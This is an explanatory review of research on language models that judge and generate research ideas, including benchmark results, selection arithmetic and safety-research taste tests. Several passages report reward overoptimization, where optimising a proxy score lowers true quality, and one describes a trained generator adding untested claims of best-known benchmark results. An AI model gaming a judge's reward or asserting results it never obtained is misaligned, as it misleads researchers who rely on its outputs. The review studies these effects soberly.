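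The judges scored the version with more substance higher in only 50.4% of comparisons, and in 55.4% when the weaker version also had the more persuasive style. Because ties counted as failures, these figures don't necessarily mean the judges were guessing, and they don't show how often the judges scored the weaker version higher. The figures are also averages, and results differed greatly between models. The table gives the results when the judges saw no related literature.

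| Judge | More substance scored higher | Plain strong idea beat persuasive weak one |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 86% | 94% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 76% | 75% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 51% | 63% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2% | 1% |

The title's claim that style wins is therefore wrong for the smallest model in the study but may be right for Llama. None of the four models was among the strongest of 2026.

Even modest shifts can change which ideas get chosen. When Ji and colleagues ranked all 600 ideas, restyling changed 4.6% of the top five and 15.9% of the top 30. Some of these changes may be justified, because human annotators found that restyling sometimes altered an idea's substance or quality. They judged that about 93% of the restyled versions they checked kept the original substance and about 90% kept the same quality, though the figure for quality fell to 82.5% among the most heavily hyped versions.

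Comparing OpenReviewer with the original Llama-3.1-8B shows what learning from examples adds, because OpenReviewer is the same model fine-tuned for scientific reviewing. Without related literature, OpenReviewer had a style shift of 0.49 points and scored the plain strong idea above the persuasive weak one 61% of the time, compared with 1.35 points and 1% for the original. But when its prompt included a fixed list of papers from the field, OpenReviewer never scored the stronger idea higher, because it gave almost everything the same score. Its style shift also fell to 0.08 points, which would look excellent if style shift were the only measure.

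Ji and colleagues also trained a small model to identify the style of each idea and warn the judges about it. With these warnings, the four judges scored the version with more substance higher in 75.9% of comparisons, and scored a strong idea written plainly above a weak one written persuasively in 89.9%. The style shift fell only slightly, from 0.57 to 0.50. The warnings therefore mainly helped the judges detect weak content, perhaps because the small model had learned to recognise the benchmark's own types of rewrite. Simply telling the judges to allow for style helped much less.

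### Comparing ideas without names or results

*IDEAREWARD* (Xin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) combined stripped text, matched pairs, newer papers and more than one proxy. A language model reduced each paper to a card with a title, research question, motivation, method and experiment plan, then replaced any names the authors had coined and rewrote the card as a proposal for future work. The cards contain no results, author names or reviews.

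The citation-based test matches papers by topic much more closely than the review-based test does. The review-based test has 1,580 pairs, each with an accepted and a rejected paper from the same conference and research area, whose average review scores differ by at least 0.5. A research area can be as broad as "generative models", which covers both text generation and blood-pressure waveforms. The citation-based test has 827 pairs of arXiv papers from the same category that appeared within three months of each other. Each pair scored at least 0.95 out of 1 on a model's measure of similarity in meaning, and one paper collected citations at least twice as fast as the other.

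A further 100 pairs include machine-written ideas, and two AI researchers decided which idea in each pair was better. They also ranked a sample of cards from the other tests, matching the labels on 88% of 50 review-based pairs and 84% of 50 citation-based pairs. The cards therefore seem to preserve most of the information needed to judge the ideas, though the researchers may have recognised some of the papers, since one of the published examples had 503 citations.

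Xin and colleagues ran 23 existing judges on the whole benchmark, then trained two of their own, both called IdeaReward, from models with 8 billion parameters. Of the 19,670 training pairs, 44% were labeled from reviews, 28% were labeled from citations, and 28% were built artificially, for instance by weakening one quality of an idea. The review and citation pairs came from earlier papers than the test pairs. The table counts ties as half right, so guessing gives 50%.

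| Judge | Accepted or rejected | More or less cited | Human or machine | Two machine ideas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IdeaReward (Qwen) | 67.8% | 72.4% | 98% | 94% |
| IdeaReward (Llama) | 67.3% | 70.3% | 100% | 91% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, prompted | 62.8% | 57.6% | 81% | 91% |
| GPT-5.5, prompted | 58.0% | 58.8% | 79% | 82% |
| DeepReviewer | 58.1% | 57.4% | 52% | 79% |
| CycleReviewer | 51.7% | 50.1% | 52% | 60% |
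| SciJudge | 51.6% | 60.6% | 20% | 52% |
| Skywork, a general reward model | 50.4% | 47.3% | 21% | 71% |

The best existing judges were Qwen3.8-27B on reviews and SciJudge on citations. InnoEval, which searches the web extensively, was too expensive to run on every pair. It scored 66% on 50 review-based pairs and 51% on 50 citation-based pairs, but with samples this small, either score could easily be off by more than ten points.

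To look for shortcuts, Xin and colleagues tested three simple rules. Picking the longer card was right 50.1% of the time on reviews and 48.7% on citations. Counting the datasets mentioned gave 51.0% and 54.0%, and counting the existing methods that the experiment plan would compare against gave 57.0% and 44.0%. Xin and colleagues describe all three rules as close to random, but 57.0% on reviews is only a point below GPT-5.5. Since the same rule fell below chance on citations, a judge that gave each card a single score and relied heavily on such counts would gain on reviews but lose on citations, whereas IdeaReward led on both.

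A combination of weak cues could still explain these results. A model that learned to weigh dozens of Konan and colleagues' simple counts together reached 61.1% on ICLR papers. Nobody has fitted the same kind of model to the cards, and its score would be a more demanding baseline than any single count.

Xin and colleagues conclude that training on one kind of label doesn't produce judgment that transfers. They base this on existing judges, mainly SciJudge, CycleReviewer and DeepReviewer. They did not train IdeaReward on reviews alone or on citations alone, which would have tested this directly. IdeaReward was also trained on thousands of cards in the benchmark's format, while the other judges were not. Its lead could come from the variety of its labels, from training on that format, or from both.

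### Why SciJudge scored 88.5% in one test and 51.6% in another

Tong and colleagues reported that SciJudge picked the ICLR paper with the higher review score 88.5% of the time. On Xin and colleagues' review-based pairs, it did no better than guessing. One explanation is that SciJudge relied on surface features that the cards remove, but the two tests differ in several other ways.

The scoring rules can't explain the gap, because Tong and colleagues used the stricter rule, which requires a correct answer in both orders. Without that requirement, SciJudge's score would be between 88.5% and about 94%.

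The difference in review scores explains much more. The ratings in Tong and colleagues' pairs typically differed by 6.1 points out of ten, while Xin and colleagues required a difference of at least 0.5. If the logarithm of a judge's odds of being right rises in proportion to the difference in ratings, a judge that is right 88.5% of the time at 6.1 points would be right about 66% of the time at two points and 58% at one point. A judge that starts at 94% would fall to about 71% and 61%. The real relation may be different, but accuracy should fall considerably even if SciJudge uses no surface features.

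The text being judged differs too. Tong and colleagues gave SciJudge real titles and abstracts, which often report results. The cards leave out results, although the reviewers had seen them when they chose their scores. Xin and colleagues also joined the fields of each card into a makeshift abstract, gave every paper the same date, and asked about the idea's potential as a proposal instead of its citations. Some of Tong and colleagues' ICLR papers date back to 2017, so SciJudge's base model may have learned in training which ones became famous. The anonymous cards make papers harder to recognize.

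But the card format can't have disabled SciJudge completely, because it predicted citations better than the other 22 existing judges using the same kind of card. The review-based pairs were also predictable to some extent, since Qwen3.8-27B reached 62.8% on them without special training. The most likely explanation is that SciJudge learned something about citations that agrees with reviewers when one paper is excellent and the other very weak, but not when the papers are closer in quality. That would make its skill narrower than 88.5% suggests, but not superficial. Running SciJudge on the original abstracts of the same 1,580 pairs would show how much of the drop is due to the cards.

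The citation results are easier to compare. SciJudge scored 82.7% on Tong and colleagues' main test and 60.6% on the cards. That main test required the more-cited paper to have at least twice as many citations as the other, a ratio similar to that on the cards, so the size of the citation gap probably explains less of the drop here. The cards' closer topic matching and missing results are more likely explanations. If topic matching is the main cause, much of SciJudge's original score came from predicting which topics attract citations.

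### Good ideas or human ideas?

IdeaReward's score of 98% to 100% on pairs of human and machine ideas is suspiciously high. The two AI researchers had a kappa of 0.84 on the 100 pairs with machine-written ideas before they discussed their disagreements, which means they agreed on roughly 92% if chance agreement was about half. IdeaReward may match the experts more often than they match each other because it is using an easier cue than quality. However, the researchers' disagreements may all have been about pairs in which both ideas were machine-written.

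One obvious surface feature a judge could learn is whether a human or a machine wrote the idea. In 826 of IdeaReward's training pairs, the human idea counted as better by default. The human ideas also came from finished papers, so their descriptions contain details that people usually learn only by doing the work. In one published example, the human plan excludes part of a dataset because it contains misleading correlations, while the machine-written plan for the same question only names two well-known datasets. A judge could learn to recognise details like these, which a real proposal would not have.

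Xin and colleagues tested whether IdeaReward simply prefers human-written ideas to machine-written ones. They took human ideas from strongly rejected or uncited papers, had models write ideas for the same research questions, and kept 60 pairs in which they judged the machine idea better. A judge that always preferred human ideas would score zero on these pairs. The two versions of IdeaReward scored 71.6% and 76.7%, so they don't simply detect authorship.

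Still, their scores were 21 to 28 points lower than on the original pairs. We would expect this drop if human authorship raised an idea's score enough to decide some pairs but not most, though the reversed pairs might also just be harder. SciJudge and the general reward models have the opposite problem, scoring 41% or less on the original pairs. Xin and colleagues attribute the general models' scores to a bias towards machine-written text.

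When both ideas were machine-written, this cue was absent, and IdeaReward's advantage nearly disappeared. Its two versions scored 91% and 94%, compared with 91% for Qwen3.8-27B without special training. With only 50 pairs, a three-point difference could easily be due to chance.

### Ideas that somebody has already published

Xin and colleagues also tested four judges on ideas that were clearly not new. They made anonymous cards from 50 papers published between January and October 2025 and asked the judges how novel the ideas were. The judges that searched the web could find anything published up to August 2026, including the original papers.

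All four often called the published ideas novel. ARIS, which searches the web, called them novel in 42% of cases and identified the original paper in 48%. InnoEval identified it in only 14%. Intern-Atlas, which searches a graph of published methods, retrieved the original 80% of the time but still rated every idea novel. Its main problem was therefore failing to use what it found, as with the novelty judges that Sternlicht and colleagues tested.

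IdeaReward was not among the four judges. Its only input is the card, so it can't detect whether somebody has already published the idea. Even if it is highly accurate on the other tests, a user could still choose a well-designed idea that has already been done.

### How much carries over

Training page-image models on more papers from one source may add little accuracy on papers from another. Konan and colleagues trained one model on about 25,000 arXiv papers and another on about 84,000. The larger training set raised accuracy on arXiv papers from 71.5% to 77.5%, but accuracy on ICLR papers rose only from 59.8% to 60.7%, no better than the 61.1% from simple counts fitted to ICLR. Almost everything the model learned from the extra papers applied only to arXiv, perhaps because the labels there are weaker. The model trained on ICLR transferred somewhat better, with 64.2% accuracy on arXiv.

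Accuracy also fell sharply between 2025 and 2026 papers, for both trained and untrained models. Training only on papers up to 2025 transferred poorly to 2026, so Konan and colleagues expect to retrain their models regularly. The results were better when the proxy was later citations. For ICLR 2025, the model's acceptance scores had a correlation of about 0.25 with citations, as high as that of human review scores.

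IdeaReward provides the strongest evidence that learned judgment holds up under several controls at once. On newer papers with names and results removed, it was right about reviews 67.8% of the time, 5 points better than the best existing judge. When topics were also closely matched, it was right about citations 72.4% of the time and led by nearly 12 points. But it was trained on both reviews and citations, so neither test shows that its judgment transfers to a measure it had not seen. The citation counts also cover at most about a year and a half, so it could still have used a shortcut that topic matching can't remove, such as favoring whichever method is currently popular within a topic.

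## What happens when a learned judge selects or generates research ideas?

A judge that is only a little better than guessing can still be useful if it has many ideas to choose from. A short calculation shows how useful it can be and under what conditions.

### What a weak judge is worth

Suppose each idea has a true quality Q and a judge gives it a score S, both measured in standard deviations from the average. Suppose also that the two are jointly normal, which means that both follow bell curves and that quality rises with the score along a straight line, with some scatter. If their correlation is r, then

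Q = r × S + √(1 − r²) × e

where e is random scatter unrelated to the score. Picking the idea with the highest score reveals nothing about its e, which is zero on average, so

expected quality of the top pick = r × expected highest of N scores

From 100 ideas, a perfect judge would pick the best, which is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. A judge with r = 0.35 would pick one 0.88 standard deviations above the mean on average. That r is realistic, since agreement between prompted models and authors who rated hypotheses about their own puzzles reached at most 0.35. A judge with this r would pick the better of two random ideas about 61% of the time.

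| Ideas to choose from | r = 0.35 | r = 0.7 | Perfect judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.54 | 1.08 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 0.88 | 1.76 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 1.13 | 2.27 | 3.24 |
| 10,000 | 1.35 | 2.70 | 3.85 |

An idea 0.88 standard deviations above average is better than about 81% of ideas, which is a good result for the cost of running a model on 100 abstracts. But a perfect judge would do almost as well with only three ideas to choose from, and the idea the weak judge picks would be worse than average about 18% of the time. Improving the judge can also help more than adding ideas. Raising r from 0.35 to 0.45 with the original 100 ideas improves the result from 0.88 to 1.13, the same gain the weak judge gets from going to 1,000 ideas.

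Better judges need more labels, however, and the returns diminish quickly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons of chatbot answers, labelled by a much larger model instead of people. Each reward model then picked the best of up to 8,192 answers. The quality of the picks grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, which rises by only 40% between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well, but a straight line did not. Aouad and colleagues derive the square-root pattern from a mathematical model much like the one above, in which someone chooses among normally distributed options using noisy comparisons.

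### When the highest scores mislead

The formula assumes that scores are as informative at the top of the range as elsewhere. Reviewers at NeurIPS were better at recognising weak papers than strong ones, so a judge that learned from their judgments could have a fairly good overall correlation and still be poor at ranking the best ideas.

Rare, large errors do more damage. If a judge's errors have heavy tails, meaning that extreme values are much more common than in a bell curve, the idea with the highest score is often the one with the largest error. Suppose r is 0.35 for most ideas, but one idea in 100 is an impressive-sounding proposal of average quality that always gets the judge's top score. The judge will pick such a proposal whenever the pool contains one.

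| Ideas to choose from | Chance that the pool has no such proposal | Expected quality of the top pick |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 0.49 |
| 30 | 74% | 0.53 |
| 100 | 37% | 0.32 |
| 1,000 | under 0.01% | 0.00 |

Even with the same judge and the same ideas, a larger pool helps at first and then makes the result worse. A test on random pairs would barely detect the problem, because only 2% of pairs would contain one of these proposals. *Whether or Where?* (2026) therefore checks how score and true value are related among a pool's top-ranked candidates, and uses held-out data to set a limit on the search. If quality itself has heavy tails, a larger pool can improve the result instead, because an exceptionally good idea may stand out even to a noisy judge.

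Training a model to maximise the judge's score is riskier than selecting from a fixed pool, because training can make rare flaws common. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) works through a case with five possible outputs, where the proxy reward overrates two rare, bad ones. Optimising for the proxy first raised the true reward to about 0.67, then lowered it to 0.40 as the bad outputs became more common.

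*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) established this pattern for language models. True quality, again measured by a larger model, rose and then fell as optimisation continued, both with reinforcement learning and when the reward model picked the best of many answers. Written criteria don't prevent this decline. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a model trained on medical questions with a rubric as its reward reached its best true score, 31.2%, after about 240 steps. By step 600 its true score had fallen, while the proxy score had risen to 72%.

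### Training models to propose ideas

Tong and colleagues used a small version of SciJudge, which had learned to pick the more cited of two papers, to train an idea generator called SciThinker. The generator reads the title and abstract of a highly cited paper and writes several follow-up ideas. SciJudge compares every pair of ideas, and each idea's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins. The training set contained 4,000 papers from the first seven months of 2025.

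Three large models, GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, then voted on whether SciThinker or the model it started from had proposed the idea with more potential impact. The 30-billion-parameter SciThinker won 81.5% of 200 comparisons, and 83.0% of another 200 based on papers published after the training period. Against the three large models, its average win rate rose from 30.3% before training to 54.2% after. In that comparison the three models were also the voters, so each helped to judge its own ideas.

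In *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact*, Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) used about 100,000 computer science papers to train a reward model and an idea generator. A language model first reduced each paper to a research goal and an idea for reaching it. They trained the reward model on half the papers to predict which of five citation categories a paper fell into, from almost no citations to at least 40 a year. They trained the generator on the other half, first to imitate the published ideas and then, by reinforcement learning, to write ideas that the reward model placed in a high category.

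The reward model chose the right category 48.0% of the time, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5 without special training, and its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.76 with the true categories. But its input included the goal as well as the idea, and each paper supplied only one idea for its goal. The reward model could therefore do well by learning only which goals attract citations. That would not help train the generator, whose competing ideas all address the same goal. Kale and colleagues do not report whether the reward model can rank several ideas for one goal.

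To evaluate the generator, they showed three OpenAI models a generated idea and the published idea for the same goal, and asked whether the generated idea was impactful by comparison. The table gives the share of about 7,500 generated ideas that each model rated impactful.

| Evaluator | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32.7% | 27.3% | 50.6% |
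| GPT-4.1 | 52.6% | 59.5% | 81.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 3.5% | 4.8% | 19.9% |
| Majority vote | 30.7% | 26.6% | 51.7% |

All three evaluators preferred the ideas written after reinforcement learning, but they disagreed about how good those ideas were. The share they called impactful ranged from 19.9% to 81.8%, and GPT-5.1, the newest of the three, was by far the strictest.

One published example suggests that the evaluators may be responding to named components and untested claims of strong results. Given the goal of detecting faked faces in images, the trained generator produced an idea whose components have names and acronyms. It included a claim that the method achieves the best known results on two benchmarks with far fewer labeled samples, although nobody had run those experiments. A single example can't show how common such claims are, but a generator can add them to any idea without evidence.

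### Using models to evaluate models

In both projects, the evaluators were different models from the judge that supplied the reward. This rules out the simplest kind of circularity, but language models may share preferences that scientists do not have. Sinhahajari and colleagues found, for example, that models favoured machine-written research questions that experts liked less.

A control experiment by Tong and colleagues suggests that shared preferences matter here too. They trained another generator with a judge that was an ordinary language model, not trained on citations. This generator's ideas beat the original model's in 73.0% of comparisons, while SciThinker's did so in 81.5%. A win rate of 50% would mean no improvement, so about three quarters of SciThinker's gain needed no citation data. The remaining 8.5 points may reflect what SciJudge learned about impact, although with 200 comparisons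 the true difference could be close to zero. On the later papers the difference was 12.5 points, which is harder to attribute to chance.

*HindSight* (Jiang, 2026) tested machine-written ideas against later research. Llama 3.3 70B wrote 100 ideas after reading a paper and searching the literature up to June 2023, and another 100 from only the name of a topic. Each idea's score depended on the citations and venue of the best closely matching paper from the next 30 months. Ideas with no close match scored zero.

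A language model rated the two groups of ideas almost equally (7.44 and 7.40 out of 10). On Jiang's measure, the ideas based on the literature scored 2.5 times as high as the others, and 81% of them matched a later paper, compared with 42% of the others. Among the ideas based on the literature, those the judge rated as more novel tended to score lower on Jiang's measure, with a correlation of −0.29.

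That negative correlation is partly a result of the method. Even a good idea can't match a later paper if nobody else had it, and Jiang acknowledges this bias towards conformity. The gap also ranges from 1.1 to 3.8 times, depending on how similar a match has to be. Llama's training data run to December 2023, so they may include some of the "future" papers, but this is unlikely to explain the gap because both groups of ideas came from the same model. The study gives good reason to doubt the judge's ratings, but it does not establish which ideas were better.

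### What happens when people carry out the ideas

The most direct way to test a research idea is to carry it out. For *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), Si, Hashimoto and Yang recruited 43 researchers in language technology and randomly assigned each of them an idea on a topic they had chosen. Experts had written 19 of the ideas, and an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, had written the other 24. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours carrying out the ideas and writing short papers on the results. Then 58 reviewers scored the papers without knowing where the ideas came from. Other experts had scored the ideas before anyone tried them.

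| Score out of 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas scored well above the human ideas at first and slightly below them at the end. Their scores fell significantly more on all four measures, but the final difference between the two groups could be due to chance. The study therefore shows that experts had overrated the AI ideas, but not whether the human ideas were better.

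Poor execution does not seem to explain the drop, since reviewers rated both groups of projects as equally faithful to the original ideas and gave their code equal marks. Reviewers had given some AI proposals credit for impractical studies. In one planned study, native speakers of many languages would rate a model's output, and a reviewer had praised this as a potential major contribution. The researcher who carried out the project used a language model as the rater instead, and a later reviewer listed that as a weakness. Six AI ideas lost a human study in this way, but leaving them out did not change the result. Before execution, reviewers had often assumed that a method would work. Afterwards they could see whether it did, and they noticed missing comparisons and heavy computing requirements.

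The experts' first scores hardly predicted the final ones. For overall quality, the correlation was 0.16 among the human ideas and −0.09 among the AI ideas. Under the selection formula, these correlations imply that the top-rated of 100 human ideas would turn out 0.40 standard deviations above average, and the top-rated of 100 AI ideas 0.23 below. With so few projects, either true correlation could be above 0.3, and noise in the reviews weakens both. Still, the experts had read full proposals, so even a learned judge that matched them perfectly might be of little use for predicting which projects will succeed.

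If computers can run the experiments, the results can replace the judge. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* describes a system that implements its own ideas for training language models and tests them. An evolutionary search, which keeps the most successful ideas and varies them, found methods that clearly beat standard ones within ten rounds. Reinforcement learning was less successful. The model settled on safe, simple ideas, which improved the average result but not the best one.

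Training that raises the average quality of ideas but reduces their variety can make the best idea worse. Suppose quality is normally distributed, and training raises the average by half a standard deviation but halves the spread. If experiments can identify the best of 100 ideas, its expected quality is 0.5 + 0.5 × 2.51, or about 1.75 standard deviations above the original average. Without the training, it would have been 2.51.

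### Comparing proposals with what researchers did next

Most ideas are too expensive to test, but a research community's later papers show which ones its members thought worth the effort. *IdeaTaste* gave AI agents the literature of four areas of computer science up to the end of 2025, had them write more than 90,000 proposals using six models, and compared these with papers published between January and August 2026. A language model summarised each proposal or paper by its type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach and research plan. Another model then checked which of these parts matched, and rarer matches counted for more.

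Even human papers seldom match one another closely, so the benchmark defines the human level as the rate at which the 2026 papers matched each other. On average, the proposals reached about 26% of that level in the literature they cited and 18% in their ideas. Making the set of proposals up to 17 times larger helped little, and the matching scores stayed well below the human level.

The agents found the researchers' problems more often than their solutions. With assigned topics in automated research, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's proposals matched the problem of 3.4% of the human papers, compared with 19.1% for other human papers. They matched the research plan of 0.1%, compared with 3.0% for other human papers. Researchers and agents both addressed the delay caused by loading parts of a large model from slower memory. The researchers retrained the model to reuse the parts it had already loaded. One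 agent proposed leaving the model unchanged and predicting which parts it would need, although another proposed the researchers' solution.

A low match rate could mean the agents found good ideas that researchers had missed. To check, eleven reviewers rated 96 proposals and 96 of the 2026 papers without being told which were which.

| Rating out of 100 | 2026 papers | AI proposals |
|---|---|---|
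| Presentation | 62.5 | 58.2 |
| Contribution | 54.0 | 45.3 |
| Soundness | 49.8 | 38.5 |
| Feasibility | 75.4 | 63.8 |
| Expected success | 70.7 | 50.4 |
| Overall | 49.5 | 38.5 |

The largest gap was in expected success, which fits the results of Si and colleagues. But the comparison favors the papers, because their authors had already done the work and could abandon approaches that failed. The reviewers also labeled 86% of the proposals as AI-written, so they were not really blind to the source.

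In *IdeaTaste*, proposals without a human counterpart scored lower for expected success than proposals that matched a human paper (46.6 against 54.2). *IdeaTaste* concludes that the unmatched proposals are weaker ideas rather than overlooked opportunities, but each group had only 48 proposals, and the overall ratings were almost the same (37.9 and 39.2). The reviewers may also have the same blind spots as the community whose choices defined a match. Models that matched more human ideas did not receive higher ratings. Llama 4 Scout matched the most and was rated lowest, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash matched few but outscored the human papers on soundness, presentation and contribution.

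### A narrower range of ideas

A collection of ideas can be too uniform even if each one is reasonable. Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026), in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, started with 11,683 published papers in machine learning and the natural sciences. For each paper, they identified four to eight earlier works that had probably led to its idea. They gave the titles and abstracts of these earlier works to nine language models and asked each model for a new idea. They then sorted the human and machine ideas by the kind of gap each idea addressed and the kind of method it used.

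The models mostly proposed connecting separate literatures, methods or kinds of evidence. Between 47.1% and 64.2% of their ideas started from the claim that these were disconnected, compared with 12.1% of the human ideas. Between 22.5% and 38.7% of the models' ideas used synthesis as the main method, compared with 5.1% of the human ideas. Human authors more often replaced a faulty component, separated two mechanisms that others had confused, or developed a formal account.

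Giving two of the models, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, summaries of the full papers did not broaden their ideas. Letting them reason at length narrowed the range further, raising the share of connecting ideas from 49.7% to 71.1% for Qwen3-8B and from 52.2% to 59.1% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The two models' ideas also resembled each other more than either resembled the human idea from the same sources, so combining several models may add less variety than one might expect.

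The task encourages connecting ideas, since the models received a handful of papers and had to find gaps across them. The human authors probably had their ideas before they chose which papers to cite. Chen and colleagues tried other prompts and found the same preference, but every prompt started from a similar list of papers. They also compared each model with thousands of authors. Any one scientist's ideas would probably look narrow by that standard, so the result matters most if many scientists come to rely on the same few models.

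*IdeaTaste* suggests that a narrow choice of topics is easier to correct than a narrow choice of approaches. When DeepSeek-V4-Flash's agents chose freely in automated research, they worked on 36 kinds of task, compared with 200 in the human papers. When they had assigned topics and could read one another's proposals, the number rose to 192. But no set of proposals reached the human level of variety in ideas in any of the four areas.

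### Human selection narrows research too

Defenders of learned judges can reply that journals already tend to undervalue unconventional work, so a judge trained on journal decisions might not make the bias worse.

The results of Chen and colleagues count against this reply, at least for generating ideas. All the human ideas they studied came from papers that had already passed peer review, yet those ideas still covered a wider range of gaps and methods than current models produced from the same literature. The comparison doesn't show what would happen if a learned judge chose among ideas written by people.

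For selection, the number of independent judges may matter more than how biased each one is. Suppose 20 funders each have a 90% chance of rejecting an unusual proposal, and they decide independently. The chance that at least one of them funds it is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. If all 20 relied on one learned judge with the same bias, the chance would be 10%. Doubling that judge's acceptance rate for unusual proposals would raise the chance only to 20%.

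The real loss would be smaller than this because human funders are not fully independent. They read the same journals and often consult the same experts. Giving each funder a different model would restore some independence, but not much if the models had all learned from the same citations and acceptances.

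## How good is AI judgment about AI and AI safety research?

AI developers hope to hand over part of AI research, including safety research, to models. That work takes both strategic taste, the ability to choose problems worth solving, and tactical taste, the ability to design good experiments on a problem and interpret the results. *TastyBench*, a December 2025 research update by Parv Mahajan and two co-authors, compares the first to picking a mountain and the second to picking a route up it. Models have recently become good at choosing experiments, at least on problems with a clear score, but most perform close to chance when tested on choosing problems.

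To test strategic taste, Mahajan and co-authors ranked 38 papers on reinforcement learning for language models by how quickly each gained citations in its first 15 months. Judge models compared the papers two at a time, based on a short statement of each paper's core idea. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 were about equally bad at recovering the ranking, and summaries of 300 to 400 words hardly helped. Gemini did better when given each paper's full introduction and methods, with a correlation of 0.525, but those sections often discuss the results.

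The papers in the test all dealt with one narrow topic and had at least 20 citations each, so none was an obvious failure. No people took the test, which its creators acknowledge is a key weakness. The low scores could mean that the models lacked taste, or that nobody could have predicted the ranking from a summary.

### Asking safety researchers instead

TASTE, the benchmark that Baig and colleagues released in August 2026, uses safety researchers' preferences as labels and includes a human comparison. Baig and colleagues started from 93 proposals that researchers had written for the Anthropic Fellows Program, a four-month fellowship in AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 inferred questions that might have prompted these proposals, such as what research would help when a system's defences score well on benchmarks but new kinds of attack still get through. It then wrote 80 proposals for each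 question. A series of filters, mostly run by models, reduced these to three for each of 45 questions, or 135 in all.

Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals. A 1 meant a typical machine-written idea, and a 5 meant an idea worthy of an experienced full-time researcher. Four researchers scored each proposal, first alone and then after discussing their disagreements in pairs. Baig and colleagues measured how often researchers from different pairs agreed on which of two proposals for the same question was better.

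| | All judgments | Strong confidence only |
|---|---|---|
| Before discussion | 53% | 59% |
| After discussion | 49% | 68% |

Discussion alone did not raise agreement. Agreement rose to 68% only when the researcher also reported strong confidence, perhaps because talking to a colleague helps people learn when their confidence is justified. The 68% comes from 58 comparisons, so the true figure could easily be 12 points higher or lower.

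A model sorted 129 disagreements from the researchers' discussions by their main cause. In 23% of them, the researchers had different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalise. In 21%, they gave different weights to importance, tractability and novelty, which discussion can't settle. In 17%, one of them had misread the proposal, which discussion can correct, and in 9%, one did not know about relevant earlier work.

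For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept pairs of proposals that one strongly confident researcher had scored at least two points apart. The two proposals could answer different questions, but no proposal could appear in more than ten pairs. This left 92 pairs, and other researchers' scores matched the labels on an estimated 77% of them. The figure is an estimate because often no other researcher had scored both proposals, so Baig and colleagues combined scores from different people. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both, agreement was 83%.

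### Nineteen models close to guessing

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored highest, at 60%, followed by Moonshot's Kimi K3 at 59%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored lowest, at 41%. With only 92 pairs, each score could be about ten points too high or too low. The 19 scores average 52% and vary about as much as 19 sets of 92 coin tosses would. If every model had guessed at random, independently of the others, the best would still have scored about 60% on average.

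Fable 5 probably did more than guess. Its accuracy rose from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer, and it reached 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. A score that high would be unlikely by luck, even with 19 models tested. But noise in the label does not explain most of Fable 5's errors, since it was right only 64% of the time on the 63 pairs where most of the other researchers agreed with the label.

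The size of the human lead is less certain. Four proposals appeared ten times each, and on the 52 pairs without them, human agreement falls to about 70% and Fable 5 scores 62%. The filters may also have made the test harder for models than for people, because they had already removed many proposals that Opus 4.6 rated low. The remaining proposals may have differed mainly in ways that models do not detect.

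The newest model in the test came out in July 2026, so the scores say nothing about stronger models released since then.

### What examples in the prompt taught

Baig and colleagues tested exemplars by putting 30 questions in the prompt, each with its three proposals and the researchers' scores, rankings and comments. The model then had to predict which of two other proposals a particular researcher had preferred. The table compares this prompt with one that contained only the question and one that included the written rubric the researchers had used.

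| Model | Bare question | Rubric | Examples | Examples and rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 46% | 60% | 54% | 59% |
| Kimi K3 | 58% | 59% | 65% | 66% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 46% | 48% | 53% | 54% |
| Opus 4.8 | 40% | 55% | 49% | 53% |
| Opus 5 | 46% | 51% | 35% | 41% |
| Average of all 19 models | 47% | 52% | 54% | 55% |

Adding examples to the rubric raised the scores of 12 models and lowered those of six. The average gain was about three points. Kimi K3 reached 66%, higher than any model scored with the rubric alone, while Opus 5 lost ten points. Most of these changes are small enough to be due to chance.

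The models drew rules of thumb from the examples. In one written justification, a model predicted that a researcher would prefer one proposal over another because the researcher usually gave 3s, marked down projects that relied on synthetic data, and had given a 2 to a proposal similar to the second. Baig and colleagues had hoped for reasoning about whether a project was tractable or would help make advanced AI go well, and they suspect the models overfit to the examples.

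That criticism is only partly fair, because the prompt told the models to predict one researcher's taste rather than use their own, so it was sensible to pay attention to that person's habits. But doing so also makes any gain hard to interpret. One researcher supplied 38 of the 92 labels and another supplied 27, so a model could improve by learning those two people's habits without learning anything that other safety researchers share.

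Examples in a prompt therefore seem to convey little general taste in safety research, but training might work better. Gong and colleagues fine-tuned on thousands of labelled pitches, whereas this test put only ninety proposals in the prompt. It did not use a comparable archive of verdicts on safety proposals.

### Order, the question and novelty

Some of the models' answers depended on which proposal came first. Baig and colleagues showed every pair in both orders and averaged the answers so that neither proposal gained an advantage. When the proposals swapped places, Qwen3.7-Max's probability changed by 25 points on average. It also changed by 16 points when the model answered an identical prompt again, so much of the change was unrelated to order. Fable 5's probability changed by only about four points in either case. Models that were more sensitive to order tended to be less accurate.

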